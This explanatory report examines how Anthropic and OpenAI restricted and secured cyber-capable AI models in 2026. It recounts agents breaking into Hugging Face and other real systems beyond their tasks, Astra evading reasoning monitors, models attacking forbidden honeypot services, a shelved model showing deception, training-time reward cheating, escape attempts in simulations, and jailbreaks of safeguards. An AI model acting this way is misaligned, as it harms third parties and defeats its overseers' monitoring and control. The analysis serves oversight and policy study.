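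Epoch AI's results support the claim about cheaper attacks, at least for building exploits. They also fit Anthropic's 2 June forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A model seven months ahead of the trend in April should be level with it by about November. If so, no restriction by Anthropic could deny attackers the ability for long, and the case for early access depends on what defenders did with those months.

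Limiting access becomes harder as the programme grows. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200. Each new partner is another place where an employee or intruder could misuse the model. The August scanning product partly avoids this problem because its users get the results without direct access to the model.

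Fixing flaws stops attackers only to the extent that they would have found the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws, defenders fix 100, and an attacker later finds 50. If the attacker's discoveries are random, about 45 of them still work. If the attacker uses a similar model that tends to notice the same flaws, most of the 50 may already be fixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides a little evidence of such overlap. It identifies 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

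### Slow patching

By 22 May, the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme's first weeks. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

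Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were still within the customary 90 days before public disclosure, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix flaws were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

The later figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic publishes both a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings, and their numbers don't match. The figures below cover findings of all severities, mostly in open-source software.

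| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found by the models | Marked fixed in the ledger | Patched, by Anthropic's higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | – |
| 30 November | – | – | 629 |

In November VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, used the ledger to argue that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with weak reports. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6 per cent. But most of those findings had not been checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of them, and that the ledger marked 5,087 as disclosed. The 217 fixes are about 4 per cent of the disclosed flaws.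 The 629 patches reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) would be about 12 per cent.

Both counts understate what the programme achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that they omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

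VulnCheck's complaint about quality has more support. The maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Exaggerated severity ratings also waste maintainers' scarce time. Garrity compared the ratings of flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way.

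Even on the higher count, flaws are being fixed too slowly to finish within a head start of a few months. Anthropic's count of fixed flaws rose by 208 between early September and the end of November, or about 17 a week. If the figures cover the same set of flaws, fixing the rest of the 5,087 at that rate would take about five years. Early access probably helped companies that could repair their own code much more than it helped volunteer-maintained software, which many of those companies also depend on.

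A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers users who have not yet installed it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies this period between a patch's release and its installation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for one such flaw in Windows in 31 minutes. If Glasswing produces patches faster than users install them, it will make some users less safe for a while. This strengthens the case for keeping exploit-building capabilities from the public, but it also casts doubt on the claim that finding more flaws quickly makes everyone safer.

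Anthropic has since increased its funding for repairs, announcing $35 million in credits in August for securing open-source software, including patching and automating the work. Credits can pay for a model to write a patch, but a maintainer still has to check it.

### Choosing who gets access

Restricted access also gives some companies an advantage over others. A security firm with Mythos Preview can find flaws and build products that a competitor without it may not match. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that OpenAI, which vets users for its own cyber models, had gained similar power.

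Anthropic says it chose organisations by how much damage an attack on them could do. That is a defensible rule for a scarce and dangerous tool, and it explains why Anthropic admitted hospitals and water systems in June. It explains the choice of launch partners less well. Microsoft, Google and Amazon maintain software that billions of people use, but they also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that were left out.

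The October programme uses formal applications, which is fairer than private lobbying. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies and has a commercial interest in the result. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind. As of November, Anthropic was still running the access programmes itself.

### The marketing objection

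Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found the data strange and objected to being asked to take the company's word for them.

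Anthropic replied that publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. As a partial substitute, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of their findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document later that produces the same code. When Anthropic releases the document describing a flaw, anyone can compare it with the published hash to confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is serious.

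Outside tests are better evidence than Anthropic's own. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulated networks. Together with Epoch AI's review, these results counter the claim that Anthropic made up the model's cyber abilities, though they don't show that the restriction was necessary.

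The restriction cost Anthropic sales, since for nine weeks it did not sell its best model to most of its customers. The loss may have been smaller than it looks, because the company could charge selected users a high price and may have lacked the computers to serve everyone. When it released Fable 5, it warned that demand would be hard to predict and planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity to keep it there. Anthropic probably believed its warning and also benefited from it, and the benefit is not evidence that the warning was insincere.

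### Why the restriction on the whole model ended

The model's hacking ability did not decline between April and June, so capability alone cannot explain why Anthropic released it. Anthropic also does not appear to have loosened its restrictions because a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model, since it reported that Fable 5 led on nearly all the benchmarks it tested.

Anthropic says it released Fable 5 because its safeguards had become good enough. The timing raises some doubt, because only seven days earlier, on 2 June, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. But that post described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's classifiers gave up precision, which makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Blocking many harmless requests let Anthropic release the model sooner,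 and it acknowledged that it wanted to release it quickly. Revenue is a plausible reason for the hurry, though Anthropic also lost some by turning away useful security and biology work.

Since June, Anthropic has restricted certain uses of its models more consistently than it has restricted access to the models themselves. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29 per cent of runs. By November, Claude Opus 5.5, a less expensive model, scored 68 per cent with its safeguards switched off, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1. The test may have changed since Mythos Preview took it, but a gap that large suggests that Anthropic now sells models to the public with more underlying hacking ability than the one it withheld in April. Security teams must still apply before Anthropic will relax the safeguards.

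Anthropic kept the whole model off general sale for nine weeks because of the danger it identified in April, and the limits on the model's most dangerous uses were still in place almost eight months later. This compromise is possible only with hosted access. A developer that publishes its model's weights would have to either release the hacking ability to everyone or withhold the model.

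## OpenAI's restricted cyber models and its first Critical rating

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview without saying in advance which ability would lead it to do so. OpenAI had named such an ability in its safety framework by April 2025, more than a year before it concluded that one of its models had it. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are therefore a better test of how a developer's actions change when a model crosses a capability threshold.

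### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with extra defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can build working exploits of every severity for zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Neither threshold depends on what rival models can do.

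The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse and a matching standard of security before it releases a High model. Before using such a model widely inside the company, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions. For a Critical model, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's top leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

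OpenAI had barely changed its definition of Critical by September 2026, but it had changed its tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag exercises because its models were scoring near the maximum, and replaced them with harder tests of building exploits and reverse-engineering programs.

### From a warning to vetted access

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It described High as including the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is close to the framework's definition of Critical. On that reading, a Critical model differs from a High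 one mainly in how many systems it can break and how little human help it needs.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to give qualified defenders access to stronger capabilities in tiers. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted security professionals. It introduced a wider initiative, Daybreak, in May (The Hacker News, 2026), and gave about 30 partners an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, according to CyberMaterial.

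OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the filters that block many security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, including finding new flaws and building exploits. The first model OpenAI launched under this arrangement was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated High.

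GPT-5.6-Cyber differed from OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly in how rarely it refused. It complied with 95 per cent of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue. The cyber model did better on one test of exploit-building, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on another under standard conditions and wrote better vulnerability reports.

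The High rating also depended on judgement, partly because the framework doesn't say how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Together, the flaws let an attacker escape one of its protective layers. The researchers had also used the model to find at least five flaws in a mobile operating system, three critical flaws in a database and more than 400 flaws in an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. OpenAI nevertheless decided that the model had not improved enough over GPT-5.6 Sol to be rated Critical.

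### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a task OpenAI had assigned them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the incident as the problem OpenAI's later cyber model was meant to address.

OpenAI's December plan had focused on misuse by outsiders. It relied on training models to refuse harmful requests, detecting abusive accounts, hiring experts to attack the company's safeguards, and vetting users. Those measures do little to stop a model that OpenAI itself is running from attacking a third party without being asked.

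OpenAI had partly anticipated the danger. Its framework required safeguards against misalignment at High and warned that a model able to get around sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment) could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. But according to the system card, OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and evaluation only after the incident, to fix the weaknesses it had revealed. By September, the company was planning for attacks by malicious users and for harmful actions that a model takes on its own, whether during development or after release.

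More capable models make this kind of containment harder. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests whether a model can exploit software resembling some of the company's internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited one of 22 targets, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, exploited ten. OpenAI says further layers of security surround such software, but a test environment that contains one model may still fail to contain a more capable one.

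The new controls rely partly on software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous plans. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in this reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But because misbehaviour was becoming harder to detect, the company was relying more on the model to behave well.

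### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited network access, encrypted weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also delaying Astra's release.

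The capability threshold best explains the timing, because OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after several days of test results. OpenAI also said that Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack better explains some of the measures. Encrypting weights protects against theft, but cutting off test environments and monitoring agents also addresses what went wrong in July.

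The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The pause was narrower, because work that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating, and that the controls it announced were the safeguards the framework had left unspecified. But a standard written beforehand would have been a firmer constraint, because OpenAI was setting these requirements after seeing the model's results, when it had a strong interest in not stopping for long.

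### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and said it was the company's first model to reach a Critical rating in cybersecurity. Astra performed much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by OpenAI and by Irregular, an outside AI security company.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
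| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack tasks | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra had the source code, internet access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra built an exploit for the kernel within 12 hours.

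Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in V8, is weaker evidence. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, and also found two unknown flaws.

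Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. These results seem to fall short of the Critical definition, which is based on breaking "many" hardened systems. OpenAI could have used them to argue for a High rating and avoided the stricter internal controls. It chose the more cautious interpretation, which is some evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

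### Why OpenAI sold a Critical model

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated High, much more tightly than access to Astra, which it rated Critical, so its ratings do not determine who can use its models.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Cyber rating | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | High | Approved Daybreak Red users |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | General customers, with safeguards |
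| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Critical | Selected Daybreak Red customers |

The difference depends on how much of a model's ability a user can reach under its safeguards. Defenders use sample exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. In a test of requests for these exploits, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent through Daybreak Blue. But Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5 per cent of the most advanced requests. Anthropic had similarly divided access in June, selling Fable 5 to the public and keeping Mythos 5 for approved partners.

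OpenAI says it can sell a model it rates Critical because the rating calls for safeguards and does not forbid a sale. The framework allows release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the model's safeguards were sufficient.

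OpenAI also argues that withholding these abilities would hurt defenders. In its cybersecurity action plan, it rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest tools to a few selected organisations. The August post on Daybreak warned that attackers would increasingly use AI and that defenders had less and less time to prepare.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the safeguards, and outsiders see only a public summary of OpenAI's report on them. Some of the published results are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters check requests that get past those refusals. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. However, OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules,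 found jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits. The company says it has added mitigations and is still testing them.

The Critical rating changed how OpenAI developed and guarded Astra much more than it changed who could buy it. OpenAI announced the possible rating on 7 August and released the model less than four weeks later. Readers of the 2025 framework, which instructed OpenAI to halt development, might have expected a longer interruption.

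### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets. OpenAI gave this version the same Critical rating as Astra.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser, two open-source programs that have been inspected and hardened for years. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. An attacker who already had ordinary user access to a machine could use the exploits to take full control of it. In Firefox, the model found 81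 new vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity.

On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The full test has 869 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. In each, the model receives a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must build an exploit that runs its own code on a remote machine and retrieves a secret string. The model gets no credit for partial progress, and a second AI system checks that it used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut.

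These results weaken one of OpenAI's earlier arguments for broad access. When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gave defenders an advantage that might shrink. GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 55 per cent of the Linux flaws it reproduced. Defenders can use a working exploit to show that a flaw is urgent, but an attacker who obtained the model would need less skill to turn flaws into attacks.

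OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which draws on the Hugging Face incident, to check whether the model attacks systems without permission. The test gives a model a difficult task and surrounds it with poorly protected services that are off-limits. Riley reports that without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when the instructions were included.

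This is a large improvement, although at that rate 10,000 unsupervised runs would still produce about seven unauthorised attacks. The results also seem to depend heavily on the setup. In another version of the test, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the forbidden services in 59.6 per cent of cases, more than ten times the rate for the cyber model built from it. OpenAI cautioned in an update to Astra's system card that a model that shows no failures in such tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

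Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If the two models have similar underlying ability, the main reason to restrict GPT-6 Cyber more tightly is that it refuses less. The conditions for using it at launch were:

- The customer needs Daybreak Red access and separate approval for this model.
- The customer can reach it only through OpenAI's API or Codex, its coding tool, and by default API requests must come from approved networks.
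- According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, organisations must use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.
- Daybreak's general rules also apply. They include identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and a legal declaration, and individual account holders must use a physical security key.

OpenAI said it would extend access to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks and create a separate group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

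OpenAI gives up some sales by limiting access, but it is also building a business from restricted models. GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to sell more to companies, and that the research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Revenue therefore helps explain why OpenAI develops these models and sells them to vetted buyers, but not why it imposes network limits and extra approvals, which make buying harder.

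### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back one finished model in 2026 because of alignment test results rather than a capability threshold. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

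The failed tests are the best explanation for the decision. A Critical rating could hardly have been the obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra already had one and had been on sale for more than three weeks, and no new incident had preceded the decision. The Hugging Face incident probably made OpenAI less tolerant of the test result, however. An agent exceeding its authorised task was the same kind of problem OpenAI had faced in July, and the company had since begun to require models to pass alignment tests before wide internal use.

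Withholding the model left OpenAI without a new flagship to compete with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google launched for cyber defenders two days after the report. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Customers who give an agent access to their files and accounts are harmed directly if it deceives them or ignores their limits, so they have reason to avoid an unreliable one. Tsoy's market model predicts more investment in preventing failures of this kind than in preventing harm to third parties.

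The delay affected GPT-6.1 Astra more than the rest of OpenAI's product line. On 26 October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. The system card for GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

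## Anthropic's protection of model weights and its delayed training run

Anthropic and OpenAI could limit who used their strongest models in 2026 because they ran those models on their own servers. Anyone who stole the weights would avoid all of these limits. Anthropic has published security commitments since 2023, so outsiders can follow how its protection changed as its models improved.

### The ASL-3 standard

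Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

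Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not established that Opus 4 needed this level of protection. It acted as a precaution, partly to test the new measures before a model definitely required them.

The ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against theft by activists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level should add little to what such attackers can already do. Against outsiders, ASL-3 is therefore roughly comparable to SL3 but doesn't reach SL4.

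Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved programs to run on company computers. The policy estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks.

The most distinctive control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, an intruder could copy them out in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives the company much longer to notice. The limit works because weights are very large, so it does little to protect small secrets such as a training method. It also does not stop an employee who can carry the weights out on a storage device.

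### The exception for insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Critics noticed a late exception for some insiders. In a footnote, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from the standard.

The footnote defines sophistication by access, not skill. Insiders count as sophisticated if they have permanent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, and as basic if they have no access. The exception therefore removed the employees who could most easily steal the weights from ASL-3's scope. RAND's SL3 covers an employee with real access, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point.

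Anthropic's reason for leaving out powerful states, that they may already have their own weapons scientists, doesn't apply well to insiders, because an employee could sell the weights to a terrorist group that the model would help a great deal. A better defence of leaving out insiders is that researchers need the weights to do their work, and guarding against all of them would slow everyone down. Requiring two people to approve access gives some protection against a single dishonest employee, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

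Anthropic accepted real burdens to protect a model that might not have needed protection. But the activation is still weaker evidence of concern than it first appears, because Anthropic loosened its standard just before declaring that it had met it.

### What changed in the 2026 versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the policy's old structure on 24 February. When announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. By July, it had revised the new version four times.

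The main change was to separate what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the 2025 policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security required | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Little change |
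| Models that dramatically speed up AI research | Security against theft by states required | Roughly SL4 recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises security research and closer monitoring | Weaker commitment |
| Insiders with access to the weights | Outside ASL-3 | Recommendation covers everyone up to the chief executive; Anthropic plans to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour | Wider aim, no guarantee |
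| Protections that aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training of comparable or stronger models | Anthropic promises delays in some situations that depend on its competitors | Weaker commitment |
| Public reporting | Key materials, with sensitive details removed | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Stronger |

The 2025 policy could have forced Anthropic to stop a training run. If a model needed ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it or an equally good temporary measure, it had to delete the weights and could not train anything as capable until the security was ready. In Version 3.4, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which leaves the decision open.

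Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research and influence the field. The company said in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument applies to theft as well as to pauses. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 30 per cent chance of having its weights stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 51 per cent. If one company cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, the combined chance falls only to about 34 per cent. The reduction is even smaller if a thief can switch to the easier target.

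But this reasoning is weaker when one developer is clearly ahead, because a thief cannot steal an equally useful model elsewhere. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits when Anthropic announced it, so protecting its weights was valuable whatever other companies did. Version 3.4 partly covers this case. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

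Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the attention to insiders and SL4 but objects to the split between plans and recommendations. He argues that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, then a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic could answer, correctly, that no single company can keep the world safe, but that doesn't explain why it should not commit to securing its own weights to the level it recommends for everyone else.

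Version 3.0 also took effect on the day Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally. Anthropic's written commitments therefore became more flexible just as its models became much more dangerous if stolen. The timing doesn't show that the model prompted the change, since the company must have drafted the policy earlier.

### The security effort of April 2026

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company made security its top priority in early April, ahead of research where necessary. It gave three reasons: well-resourced attackers would want a model as capable as Mythos, the company's own use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure faster than it could protect it.

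Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

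Cutting permanent access gives some of the insiders whom the 2025 footnote left out fewer opportunities, and blocking outgoing traffic extends the idea behind the earlier speed limits. Greater capability is a good explanation for these changes, because Anthropic began them when it had a much stronger model and more than three months before it disclosed any serious incident with its own models.

That disclosure, on 30 July, concerned three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside tester mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's own security had not failed, but the company had concentrated on its training and internal systems and paid too little attention to tests, especially those run by outsiders. It paused its cyber tests until it had added better isolation and monitoring that could stop a model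 while it was acting.

Anthropic was also trying to correct faults in its training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, and a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. In February, the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after finding signs of cheating. In April, it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. To test how such faults affect a model's behaviour, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems.

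### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay alongside a proposal for federal legislation.

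*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of Amodei's statement. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than it then had. It delayed the training run mainly to protect the next model's weights better and to align the model more reliably. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

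Delaying pretraining protects a model's weights more than delaying its release would, because the weights exist from the start of training and someone could steal a partly trained copy long before the public hears of the model. Moving a large training run to more secure computers halfway through would also be disruptive, so the best time to improve security is before the run begins.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reproduces much of TechCrunch's account of the work. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the running of models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They were to:

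- find and fix vulnerabilities in the company's systems
- set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running sensitive models
- replace software from outside suppliers with software written inside the company
- remove faulty practice tasks and unsuitable pretraining data

Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, and Amodei expected them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The company could also keep selling its existing models, including those it had released earlier in November.

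After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. This gives researchers some time to study the model before it contributes to the next one. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

This waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help create better models, which then speed up the next round of development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for recommending roughly SL4 security at a doubling of the rate of progress,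 observed or expected, that is plausibly due to automated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The policy probably didn't require the delay. It commits Anthropic to wait when the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the filing supports the view that Anthropic was responding to its models' growing capability, since the company expected its next models to be more dangerous if it lost control of their weights, and it paused before training one.

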